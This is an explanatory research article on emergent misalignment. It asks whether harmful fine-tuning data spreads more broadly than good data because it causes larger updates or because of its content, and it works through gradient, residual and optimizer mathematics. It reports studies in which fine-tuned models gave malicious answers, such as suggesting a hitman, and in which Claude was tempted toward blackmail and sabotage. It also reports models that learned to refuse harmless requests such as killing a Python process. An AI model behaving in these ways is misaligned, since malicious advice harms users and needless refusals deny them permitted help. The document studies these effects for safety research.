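# Does the size of the update explain why bad fine-tuning data generalizes more broadly than good data?

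## Emergent misalignment, emergent alignment and the gap between them

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears in a language model after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) describes a model that learned to write insecure code and then suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. Emergent alignment is broad improvement in behaviour after fine-tuning on good examples from one narrow domain. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment many times since early 2025. They have demonstrated emergent alignment less often, and it tends to be slight in a model that already behaves well. "The gap" refers to this difference in strength between the two effects.

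One explanation of the gap is that bad data generalizes more broadly because it changes the model more. A safety-trained model already gives good answers a high probability, so training on more of them changes it little, while harmful answers are improbable and cause a large update. The rival view is that what the model learns from the data matters, and that the gap would remain even if good and bad data changed the model equally.

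### Fine-tuning and scoring

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further after its general training, using pairs of prompts and answers. It adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) to make those answers more probable. In safety training, developers use fine-tuning and related methods to make a model refuse dangerous requests and otherwise behave decently. A "helpful-only" model has learned to follow instructions but has not had safety training.

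Many of the experiments below use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which train fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, so the layer computes with W + (α/r)BA. B and A are thin matrices, the rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and α sets its scale.

Researchers usually have a second model, the judge, grade the fine-tuned model's answers. In the insecure-code work, the judge was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It gave each answer one score from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and another for coherence, since a cruel answer can still be coherent. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* excludes answers with coherence scores below 50 and counts the remaining answers as misaligned if their alignment scores are below 30.

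Some studies report the share of misaligned answers, and others report the average alignment score. The average can rise from 78 to 82 without any answer crossing the misalignment threshold of 30, so subtracting a gain in the average score from an increase in the share of misaligned answers does not give the size of the gap.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. Each answer contained only code with a security vulnerability, without comments, explanations or warnings, and the requests did not mention security. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks.

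Betley and colleagues asked GPT-4o, fine-tuned on insecure code, eight free-form questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored user might try. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, and the effect nearly vanished in weaker models. Training on secure code did not produce similar behaviour, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user openly asked for it. The fine-tuned model typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, unlike models trained on examples of compliance with such requests, so it had not merely lost its safety training.

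How large the effect is depends a good deal on what one asks. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the eight questions were a selection made afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, and that on the 48 questions fixed in advance the misalignment rate was 6%, not 20%. They repeated the experiment with a broader test of 240 sentence openings for the model to complete. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of twelve open models, though, only two did so on both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. (A further three did so on one seed.)

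In that replication, Schreiber and Goldstein define emergent misalignment as the difference between a model trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code, because even secure-code training degraded alignment somewhat. Good narrow data therefore does not necessarily improve a model. Models that started out better aligned also lost more alignment (r = −0.60, a correlation that held after controlling for model size). Schreiber and Goldstein interpret this as erosion of existing alignment, but acknowledge that it may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. The surprise account also predicts this pattern, since harmful answers should be least probable in the best-aligned models.

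### Good and bad answers in the same domains

The most direct comparison of good and bad data comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user queries in each of eight domains: health, law, education, career development, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each domain, GPT-4o then wrote correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect answers. The researchers also generated secure and insecure answers to the original coding prompts. They fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4o on each dataset with three different seeds and tested every copy on 44 prompts. A stricter judge counted answers as misaligned only if they showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

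Only the incorrect datasets produced broad misalignment, and all of them did. Bad advice had a stronger effect than bad code, which Wang and colleagues attribute to how they generated the data rather than to anything special about code.

The comparison holds the domain, the number of examples and the writer constant, but not how probable the answers were before training. GPT-4o wrote the correct answers and was then trained on them, so they should be close to what it would have written anyway. It also wrote the incorrect answers, but under an instruction to be wrong, which the training pairs leave out. Without that instruction, the incorrect answers are presumably quite improbable. The design therefore varies harmfulness and surprise together, and either explanation predicts a large effect on only one side. The good side of the comparison also has a ceiling effect, because GPT-4o gave practically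 no malicious answers before training, which left almost no room for a good dataset to lower the rate.

Training on subtly incorrect answers led to slightly more misalignment than training on obviously incorrect ones. From inspection, the obviously incorrect answers were often cartoonish (a person should never see a doctor), and one would guess that they surprise the model more. If so, greater surprise did not come with broader generalization here. This evidence is weak, because models trained on the cartoonish answers more often gave satirical or absurd replies. Those replies count as incoherent under the judge's rubric, so the misalignment measure may have missed some of these models' misbehaviour.

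Wang and colleagues ran the same datasets on a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which started with a misalignment score of 7%. The bad datasets made it about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had finished only its general training. It too became misaligned on insecure code, and at a higher rate than the instruction-tuned version, though in that setting it is hard to tell insecure code from misaligned speech. Safety training is therefore not necessary for the effect. This counts against a version of the surprise account in which safety training is what makes harmful answers improbable. A weaker version could still hold, because a model that answers every query may still assign a low probability to incorrect medical advice.

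Good data can also have a strong and broad effect if the model is already misaligned. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, brought the score down to 0.5% in the same number of steps. They call this emergent re-alignment. The result fits both explanations. A misaligned model should give good answers low probability, which would make the updates large, but it may also be easy to push a model back to the character it had for most of its training.

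### Tests of emergent alignment

An ordinary model can show emergent alignment only in a domain where it still has something to learn. *Some Generalizations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a student project for a Harvard course on AI safety, notes that current models already answer the usual test questions well, so it is unsurprising that misalignment is easy to induce. Training on good answers to these questions would mostly repeat what the model already says, and a test built from them could hardly detect an improvement. The students therefore looked for two domains where the model's answers could be more accurate or otherwise better, though not necessarily misaligned. The domains also had to be far enough apart that progress in one would not trivially carry over to the other.

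The students chose bioethics for training and environmental policy for testing. Bioethics had the advantage of a rough standard of correctness, the field's Four Principles, which a model can apply when writing the training answers. GPT-4o wrote 50 seed questions, varied details such as ages and treatments to produce 600, then repeated the procedure to produce 6,000. It also wrote the answers, with the Four Principles in its prompt. The students trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has only about a billion parameters, on these question-answer pairs for eight epochs (passes through the data) with a rank-16 LoRA.

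On 50 environmental-policy questions, the average alignment score rose from 77.6 to 82.4 and coherence rose from 81.8 to 84.9. An earlier attempt with about 600 examples had no effect.

The 95% intervals for alignment do not overlap (75.9 to 79.2 before, 81.8 to 83.1 after). However, they come from repeating each judgment ten times, so they mainly describe noise in sampling and judging, not how much the result would vary over fresh training runs. It is also unclear how much of the gain is alignment in a moral sense. The example in the post concerns fishing quotas that would cost communities their livelihood. The original model listed pros and cons, counted the same consideration on both sides and never answered the question. The fine-tuned model gave a shorter reply that stated an opinion, and the judge's score rose from 75 to 85. The second answer is better, but mostly because it addresses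 the question. A small model trained on a much larger model's answers might learn to do that whatever the subject. On this evidence, emergent alignment exists but is modest. The average score rose by just under five points, and this took ten times the amount of data that had no effect.

Later work on larger models found bigger effects under different conditions. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a helpful-only model from Mistral-7B. Over 90% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, were harmful. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 1,000 examples each, of which 500 were ordinary helpful answers and 500 were safe replies to requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Another model had written the safe replies by criticizing and revising harmful ones according to one of four written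 ethical codes. The two categories and four codes gave eight narrowly fine-tuned models.

All eight models became much safer across HarmBench, including on a category that the researchers had filtered out of the training data (weapons for the harassment models, misinformation for the others). Even the worst of the eight gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model. In the bioethics project, by contrast, 600 examples had no effect. The obvious difference is that the starting model here complied with nearly everything, so it had a great deal to learn from refusals. The generalization is also narrower than that from insecure code to talk of enslaving humanity. Requests for help with harassment and with weapons call for much the same response, so one might call this transfer between neighbouring tasks. Del Pinal and colleagues do have evidence that the models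 learned more than refusal. They also tested agreement with statements of ethical belief, and most of the narrow models leaned towards the ethical theory behind their own training data.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic test on a far larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The model initially acted unethically in 22% of cases when fictional scenarios tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) of the model resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated answers under extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning and removed the instructions before training, which lowered the rate to about 3%, or 1% with a larger dataset. They got the same improvement with just 3 million tokens of quite different data,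 conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice.

This good data generalizes well, from conversation to autonomous action with tools. It doesn't exactly mirror the data in the insecure-code experiment, because it was narrow in format but fairly wide in subject, with dilemmas that drew on all parts of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour works better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. That seems to favour content as the explanation, but here too the better content may have come in answers that were less probable for the model. The demonstrations that barely helped were the model's own ordinary answers with the bad ones filtered out, so it would already have given them high probability. The answers that helped came from a prompt that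 was absent in training, or from a rewriting step, and were probably less expected. When the researchers left out the rewriting of the advice, the misalignment rate was 19%.

### Two explanations of the gap

Researchers still dispute the cause of emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) groups the proposed explanations by whether they appeal to a latent misaligned persona, the intent or context that the data implies, or the training process itself. The surprise account belongs to the last group. The size explanation starts from the pre-update loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives the tokens of the training answers before any fine-tuning on them. This loss is high when the answers are improbable.

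1. Harmful answers have a higher pre-update loss than good answers.
2. A higher loss gives larger gradients, the gradient being the vector of derivatives that tells the training procedure how to adjust each weight.
3. Larger gradients give a larger parameter change, that is, a larger difference between the weights after and before fine-tuning.
4. A larger parameter change spreads further beyond the training domain.
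5. So the gap is a difference in size: harmful data generalizes more broadly because it changes the model more.

Premise 1 is about particular models and datasets, and anyone with access to the model's probabilities can check it. Premises 2 and 3 depend partly on mathematics and partly on how training proceeds, including the learning rate and the number of steps. The size explanation depends most on premise 4, but a large change might affect only coding. Premise 4 also doesn't specify what form a change takes if it spreads. It could spread as incoherence or a new writing style rather than as malice, so the explanation must also assume that what spreads resembles what the data contained.

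The content explanation starts with general training, in which a model learns from text in the voices of many kinds of character, including cruel, reckless and sarcastic ones. Later training settles it on a helpful assistant. If fine-tuning then presents thousands of answers in which the assistant quietly gives people bad code or dangerous advice, the model could learn a separate bad habit for that one domain. But it could also lower its loss on all the examples at once by drawing more on a character who would give such answers, and that character's views on other matters could then affect the rest of its behavior. Good answers are what the helpful assistant would have given anyway, so learning them requires no new character and has no comparable effect on other subjects.

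Wang and colleagues found support for this inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separately interpretable features. They named one feature the "toxic persona" because the texts that activate it most are typically toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar structure that is common to four unrelated domains and present before any fine-tuning. Blocking that structure in the model's internal activity throughout training reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero. This is good evidence that the broad effect comes from a shared character. Size could still matter, because the character might need a large update to take over.

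A little calculus makes the disagreement precise. Let M be some measure of broad behaviour, such as the average alignment score on unrelated questions, and let Δθ be the parameter change. For small changes,

change in M ≈ ∇M · Δθ = ‖∇M‖ ‖Δθ‖ cos φ,

where ∇M is the direction in weight space that raises M fastest and φ is the angle between that direction and the change that training made. Two runs that start from the same model have the same ∇M. If one moves M much further than the other, then either its ‖Δθ‖ is larger, as the size explanation holds, or its change lies more nearly along the line that matters for broad behaviour, as the content explanation holds. It can of course be both. Fine-tuning may also go beyond the range in which this approximation is any good.

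The two views predict different results when a good-data run and a bad-data run change the model by the same amount. If the size of the update fully explains the gap, both runs should generalize equally broadly, but if the content of the data does, the bad-data run should still generalize more broadly.

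## Pre-update loss and the size of the gradient

Premise 2 of the size explanation, that a higher loss gives a larger gradient, holds only up to a point; the gradient stops growing long before the loss does. Premise 1, that harmful answers have the higher loss, needs a better measure of surprise than the raw loss, because some of the loss comes from the unpredictability present in all text, and that part does not, on average, push the model in any direction.

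### From loss to residual

At each position in a text, a language model computes one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_V into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

If the next token in the training answer is y, the cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to y:

ℓ = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j).

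With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The pre-update loss is the average of ℓ over the training answers.

To see which way training pushes the logits, differentiate ℓ with respect to each z_k. The second term contributes p_k. The first contributes −1 for the correct token and nothing for the others. The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore

∂ℓ/∂z = p − e_y,

where e_y is the one-hot vector, with a 1 at y and 0 everywhere else. This difference is the residual. Gradient descent goes the opposite way, so it pushes the correct token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p_y and pushes every other logit down in proportion to that token's probability. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, treats the residual as a force on the model's predictions, with a strength and a direction that both matter.

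A simple measure of the residual's strength is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is 2(1 − p_y). If the correct token has a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105 nats and the summed residual is 0.2. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.61 nats and the summed residual is 1.98. At 0.0001, the loss doubles to 9.21 nats, but the summed residual rises only to about 2.00, its upper limit. Since p_y = exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is the loss, the summed residual equals 2(1 − exp(−ℓ)). It is about twice the loss when the loss is small, and it reaches 95% of its upper limit at 3 nats.

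The residual is therefore much larger for an unlikely token than for a likely one, but hardly any larger for an extremely unlikely token than for an unlikely one. Wang and colleagues' cartoonishly incorrect answers presumably had a higher loss under GPT-4o than the subtly incorrect ones, but they did not misalign it more. If the tokens that made the answers incorrect were already improbable in both datasets, their residuals would have been nearly equal, and the size explanation would predict little difference in misalignment.

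Average loss also doesn't show how the surprise is spread over an answer. Take two answers of ten tokens, each with an average loss of 1 nat. In one, every token has a probability of 0.37, so the residual is 1.26 at every position. In the other, the model is practically certain of nine tokens and gives the tenth a probability of 0.00005, so the average residual is only 0.2. The average gradient with respect to the logits is therefore about six times larger in the first answer. An even spread gives the largest average residual possible for a given average loss. Bad advice may well resemble the second answer, since it is mostly ordinary fluent prose, with the harm in a dosage or a missing "not".

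### Excess loss

A model can have a high loss on text that it wrote itself. If it assigns substantial probability to several continuations, its loss is positive on whichever one it samples. Training on such text should still leave the model unchanged, as a short derivation shows.

Let q be the distribution from which the training tokens come in a given context, and p the model's distribution in the same context. The expected loss is

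−Σ_k q_k log p_k = −Σ_k q_k log q_k + Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k).

The two sides are equal because the log q_k terms cancel. The first term on the right is H(q), the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text is even to someone who knows exactly how its author chooses words. The second is the KL divergence from the data to the model, written D(q‖p). It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so D(q‖p) and D(p‖q) usually differ. D(q‖p) is the excess loss, the part of the pre-update loss that fine-tuning could in principle remove.

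The expected residual is Σ_k q_k(p − e_k) = p − q. If the model wrote the answers itself, sampling from its unaltered probabilities (temperature 1), then q = p. The excess loss and the expected gradient at the first step are then both zero, although each sample has a positive loss and a nonzero residual.

The table uses a model with only two possible tokens, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, to show how much loss and excess loss can differ. The sizes in the last two columns are sums of absolute values.

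| Share of token A in the training data | Expected loss | Entropy | Excess loss | Average size of the single residuals | Size of the average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (the model's own samples) | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.357 | 0 | 0.357 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.950 | 0.611 | 0.339 | 1.16 | 0.80 |

The data consisting only of token A has the lowest loss of the three datasets, but it steadily pushes the model towards certainty. The model's own samples have a higher loss and produce no net push. Raw loss would therefore rank these two datasets in the wrong order, while excess loss ranks them correctly. Pinsker's inequality explains why excess loss generally works. The absolute values of the average residuals sum to at most √(2D(q‖p)), so if the excess loss is small, the average push on the logits must be small too.

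Answers that a model generates at low temperature, or that researchers filter, are therefore not quite on-policy data, even though the model wrote every word. If researchers keep a share a of a model's samples, the KL divergence from the kept samples to the model is −log a per sample. Anthropic's filtered transcripts, for example, barely improved Claude Sonnet 4. If roughly 78% of the raw transcripts were good, as the model's behaviour in the test scenarios suggests, then keeping only those gives an excess loss of about 0.25 nats for a whole transcript, which averaged some 3,000 tokens. That loss is very small, so the size explanation would lead us to expect a small effect like the one observed.

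Excess loss is harder to measure than raw loss, because one rarely knows the entropy of the data. But if a model wrote the answers under a special instruction, one can score each answer with and without the instruction in the prompt. If the model sampled its answers at temperature 1, the average difference between the two log-probabilities is the excess loss. This would work for the incorrect advice in the study by Wang and colleagues. Scoring the correct advice too would directly test premise 1 in the setting where the gap is clearest.

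The expected gradient on on-policy data is zero only for fresh samples, so it is zero at the first step but can become nonzero over repeated passes through the same data. A fixed set of 6,000 answers has accidents of wording that do not average out completely, and after several epochs the model begins to memorize them. It is then learning those particular answers rather than the distribution they came from.

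### How one update reaches other prompts

The logits are not what training adjusts. It adjusts the weights, and the weights affect every prompt. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the logits on input x with respect to all the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss at one token is

∇_θ ℓ = J(x)ᵀ(p − e_y).

A large residual gives a large gradient only if the logits on that input are sensitive to the weights, so two tokens with the same loss, or even the same residual, can have gradients of different sizes.

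Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how learning one example changes a model's predictions on another. Their starting point is a single step of gradient descent on a training input x_u, after which they look at the model's log-probabilities on an observed input x_o. For a small learning rate η, the change in those log-probabilities is roughly J's effect at x_o multiplied by the step in the weights. Substituting the gradient above gives

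change in log p(x_o) ≈ −η · A(x_o) · K(x_o, x_u) · (p(x_u) − e_y),

with an error of order η². The residual on the right is the source of the change. K(x_o, x_u) = J(x_o)J(x_u)ᵀ is the kernel (in full, the empirical neural tangent kernel), a table with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. It describes how strongly a push on the logits at x_u carries over to the logits at x_o. A(x_o) converts the change in logits into a change in log-probabilities, which depends on what the model already predicts there. If all logits rise equally, for instance, A cancels the rise, since the probabilities stay the same.

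Ren trained a small classifier of handwritten digits for one step on a picture of a 4, then examined its predictions on other pictures. The step noticeably raised the probability of the answer "4" for a picture of a 9, which looks similar, but barely changed it for a picture of a 0. The residual was the same in both cases, so the difference could only come from the kernel and the model's existing predictions for the 9 and the 0.

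Good data can also affect a language model well beyond the data's domain, in ways that nobody wants. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The models came to reject more than 20% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. Lu and colleagues estimated that the kernel was particularly large between the toxic prompts and the harmless ones that sound dangerous, and fairly stable throughout training, which helps explain why refusals spread to those requests.

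The sensitivity term A also helps explain the ceiling in tests of emergent alignment, because A's row for a token is close to zero when that token already has almost all the probability.

### Good and bad answers to the same prompt

Suppose a good and a bad answer to the same prompt begin with different tokens, g and b. When the model predicts the first token, its input is only the prompt, so p, K and A are the same for both answers. The two updates differ only in the residual, which is p − e_g for the good answer and p − e_b for the bad one.

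If only two tokens are plausible, so that p_g + p_b = 1, the residuals for the good and bad tokens are −p_b(e_g − e_b) and p_g(e_g − e_b), which point in opposite directions. Let D = −ηAK(e_g − e_b). Training on the bad token changes the observed log-probabilities by p_g · D, and training on the good token changes them by −p_b · D. With p_g = 0.9 and p_b = 0.1, training on the bad token changes the log-probabilities on every other prompt nine times as much as training on the good token, in the opposite direction.

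At such a fork, the size explanation is correct for the first step. The good and bad updates differ only in strength and sign, and their relative strength depends only on the probabilities the model assigned before the update. The same arithmetic fits the rapid re-alignment that Wang and colleagues observed, since p_b is large in a misaligned model.

When more than two tokens are plausible, the residuals need not be opposites, because each also pushes down the other tokens that were likely under the model. K is a matrix, so it may amplify a push towards one token more than an equally strong push towards another. All of the difference still comes from the residual's size and direction.

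This stops being true at the second token. During fine-tuning, a model predicts each token from the prompt and the preceding tokens of the dataset's answer, not from tokens it generated itself. Once the good and bad answers differ, the model's inputs differ too, and so in general do its predictions and the kernels. Ren extends the decomposition to whole answers by summing over tokens, with the input at each position including everything before it. The formula has the same form, but we can no longer treat the kernel as constant and attribute the remaining difference to surprise. Even if the next token is equally surprising in both, a partial answer giving reckless medical advice may have a stronger link to questions about ruling the world than one giving sound advice, which would be an effect of content.

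Lu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by analysing only the first token, arguing that it largely decides whether a model refuses. This is reasonable for refusals, where the first word, such as "Sorry" or "Sure", shows whether the model will comply. It is much less reasonable for the data that causes emergent misalignment, because secure and insecure code may share their first twenty tokens, and the harmful part of bad advice may not appear until the third sentence.

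Some evidence suggests that the wording of an answer alters the kernel. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, to reassemble pictures cut into nine pieces. In one dataset the answers gave only the order of the pieces, and in others some reasoning came first. Zhang and colleagues could not compute the kernel directly, so they calculated a lower bound. They measured how much the training changed the model's log-probabilities on an older task, locating objects in images, and divided that change by the sizes of the residual and the sensitivity term. The bound was much larger for the answers without reasoning than for those with it, although the task was the same.

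Because the residual has a maximum, Zhang and colleagues infer that the kernel is the main factor in how much a model forgets. That goes a little far, since the residual can still range from 0.2 to 2, a tenfold difference between expected and unexpected tokens. The kernel was also not decisive in one of their own results. On the 3B model, reasoning written by GPT-4o generally had a smaller bound than reasoning from a version of the model itself, yet it caused more forgetting. They put this down to its higher loss.

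### Measured gradients on harmful and harmless data

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured gradients while training a model on risky and safe answers to the same questions. They started with 6,000 financial questions and risky answers that earlier researchers had used to produce emergent misalignment, and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each question. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, for about 700 steps each. They used rank-32 adapters on all the modules that such adapters usually modify.

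Gradient norms were lower in the safe phase than in the risky phases, and they spiked each time the data changed. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model resists misalignment, so risky data requires larger updates. The size explanation predicts this pattern.

The safe answers, however, were considerably longer than the risky ones. Trainers commonly average the loss over tokens, and length alone can then lower the gradient norm because the gradients of different tokens point in partly different directions and partly cancel. If the directions were unrelated and the tokens equally hard to predict, an answer four times as long would have a gradient half as large. The later tokens of a long answer also tend to be easier to predict, which can also lower the norm. Rao and colleagues later shortened the safe answers to match the risky ones, which changed their conclusions about realignment considerably,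 but they do not report gradient norms for the matched data.

The model trained on risky answers for 700 steps before it saw the safe ones, so the comparison does not show how surprising either kind was to the original model. The risky phase should have made safe answers more surprising, which would make their low norms more striking. But it had also made the model familiar with the subject and the questions, which would make any financial answer easier to predict. Familiarity alone cannot explain the norms, since they rose again in the third phase, when the model returned to answers it had already seen. Answer length could explain both the fall and the rise.

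The adapters probably did not cause the dip. In the correction (α/r)BA, the gradient for A contains B as a factor, and B normally starts at zero. As B grows, the gradient for A tends to grow too, which would make the gradients in later phases look larger, not smaller.

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured gradients before fine-tuning, which is closer to what premise 1 requires. The paper is about companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. The company first trains the model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tunes it on a customer's dataset, which may mix ordinary task examples with harmful requests and compliant answers. The paper reports the gradient norm of each example, computed separately at the start of the second stage. After standard safety training, the harmful examples had larger gradients than the benign ones, large enough to strongly influence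 the combined update.

This supports the size explanation, but in a setting that favours it. The model had just learned to refuse such requests, so a compliant answer was extremely unexpected. The examples that produce emergent misalignment pair innocent questions with answers that are less conspicuously wrong. The harmful and benign examples in the customer's data also differed in prompt, format and task, as well as in harm. Finally, the norm of a single example's gradient includes the part that would cancel in an average over many examples. In the two-token model above, the individual residuals of on-policy data have an average size of 0.84, compared with 0.60 for the data with only token A, but the on-policy residuals sum to zero.

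To shrink the gradients on harmful examples, Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during safety training on how far the loss on harmful answers could fall within a small distance ρ of the current weights. For small ρ, this drop is approximately ρ times the gradient norm, so the penalty makes the gradient smaller. Harmful examples ended up with smaller gradients than benign ones, even though the rest of the training objective, which rewards refusals, kept the loss on harmful answers high.

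High loss can therefore occur with a small gradient. The residual stays close to its maximum wherever the model assigns a token very low probability, so J, the sensitivity of the logits to the weights on those inputs, must have changed. Premise 2 thus usually holds for ordinarily trained models, but it is not a law. This model was trained to break the link between high loss and a large gradient, and there is no particular reason to think that ordinary safety training does anything similar.

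A small gradient at the start also does not guarantee a small effect at the end. Enough fine-tuning overcame Booster, an earlier defence whose update rule, Nguyen and colleagues note, is a special case of theirs. When they tested it on datasets with 20% harmful examples, its harmful score (lower is safer) rose from 1.62 after fine-tuning on 500 examples to 9.06 with 1,000, 31.76 with 1,500 and 44.49 with 2,500.

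The opposite also occurs, since large gradients shrink as training succeeds. When Ren fine-tuned models of between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, the log-probability of the training answers rose steadily. Rephrased versions of those answers became more probable at first, then less probable. In Ren's explanation, the residual shrinks as the model learns the exact wording, until it no longer raises the probability of similar answers enough to offset the downward pressure that comes from probabilities having to sum to one. A dataset that starts with ten times the gradient therefore need not produce ten times the change.

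### Style and authorship

Harm is only one of many reasons a model might assign a low probability to an answer. Another is that the answer is written differently from how the model writes. Besides the bare answers, Zhang and colleagues had two sets of reasoning for their jigsaw puzzles. GPT-4o wrote one set after being given the correct solutions. The other came from a copy of the model that had learned the puzzles through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts. Both sets were harmless and led to correct solutions, but the original model had a clearly higher perplexity on GPT-4o's reasoning than on the trained copy's. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 2 corresponds to 0.69 nats per token.) The same difference appeared with the text-only models Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 7B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

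Training on the surprising style also did more damage to another ability. The 7B model learned the puzzles about equally well from both sources, solving 78% after training on GPT-4o's reasoning and 81% after training on a related model's. But its score on a test of locating objects from descriptions fell from 90.0 to 52.5 with GPT-4o's reasoning, and only to 81.4 with the related model's. So harmless but surprising data can impair unrelated abilities. This was a loss of competence, though, which is different from a model expressing a wish to enslave humanity.

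Format can have a similar effect within the first few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) shows this for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model. The paper tracks the gradient norm at each token position during fine-tuning on two harmless tasks, writing database queries and summarizing chats.

The gradient norms were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, and the same pattern appears when the training data is harmful. A chat model usually opens with a conversational phrase, so it assigns low probability to an answer that begins directly with a query. The paper suggests that the large updates from these first tokens overgeneralize and disrupt the model's habit of opening with a refusal, which would explain why even benign fine-tuning can make a model less safe.

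A comparison of good and bad data can therefore mislead if the two sets differ in who wrote them or how. Good data can also be surprising to a model. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on correct advice in its own style, but that style was presumably unfamiliar to the small Llama in the bioethics project. In the financial dataset of Rao and colleagues, Qwen wrote neither the safe nor the risky answers, so both would have had some excess loss from authorship, apart from any loss due to harmful content.

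Surprise may also be less separate from content than the size explanation assumes. Zhang and colleagues prove that the one-step influence between two examples is symmetric. Training on u changes the log-probability of v by approximately η∇log p(u) · ∇log p(v), and the dot product is the same in either order. They use this symmetry to explain why training on a model's own style of reasoning does little damage. Earlier training made that reasoning probable, so training on it should in turn support what the model learned earlier.

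The argument extends to safety training, though Zhang and colleagues do not apply it there. If teaching a model to refuse one request also makes it less likely to give a harmful answer to another, then by symmetry, training on that harmful answer should make the refusal less likely. The harmful answer has a high loss because safety training made it less likely, and for the same reason its gradient points against what the model learned in that training. A high loss would then indicate the update's direction as well as its size. This can be only part of an explanation, since base models without safety training also become misaligned. It also holds only to the extent that the kernel stays roughly constant between stages of training.

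## Parameter change and KL divergence as measures of how far a model has moved

Even if harmful answers give larger gradients than good ones, the size explanation also requires that larger gradients move the weights further from where they started (premise 3). Whether they do depends mainly on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Most fine-tuning of language models uses Adam or its close relative AdamW, and with these the size of the gradients largely cancels out.

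The gradient norm describes a single training step. The path length is the sum of the lengths of all the steps a run takes through weight space, while the parameter change is the straight-line distance between the first and last weights. The parameter change can never exceed the path length, and it is much smaller if training moves the weights back and forth. For example, a model that trains on risky answers and then on safe ones may have a long path but finish near its starting weights.

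### How Adam turns gradients into steps

Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weights. A gradient ten times as large gives a step ten times as long, so for a single step, premise 3 follows directly from the update rule.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed a different rule. For each weight, it keeps one running average of the gradient g and another of its square:

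m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

step = −η · m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

Both averages start at zero and are too small early on, so m̂ = m_t/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v_t/(1 − β₂ᵗ) correct for this. The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε prevents division by zero.

Multiplying every gradient by a constant c also multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by c, so the step stays the same. The cancellation is not quite exact because of ε, but this rarely matters. In a model with 7 billion weights and a gradient norm of 1, a typical gradient entry is about 0.00001, a thousand times larger than ε.

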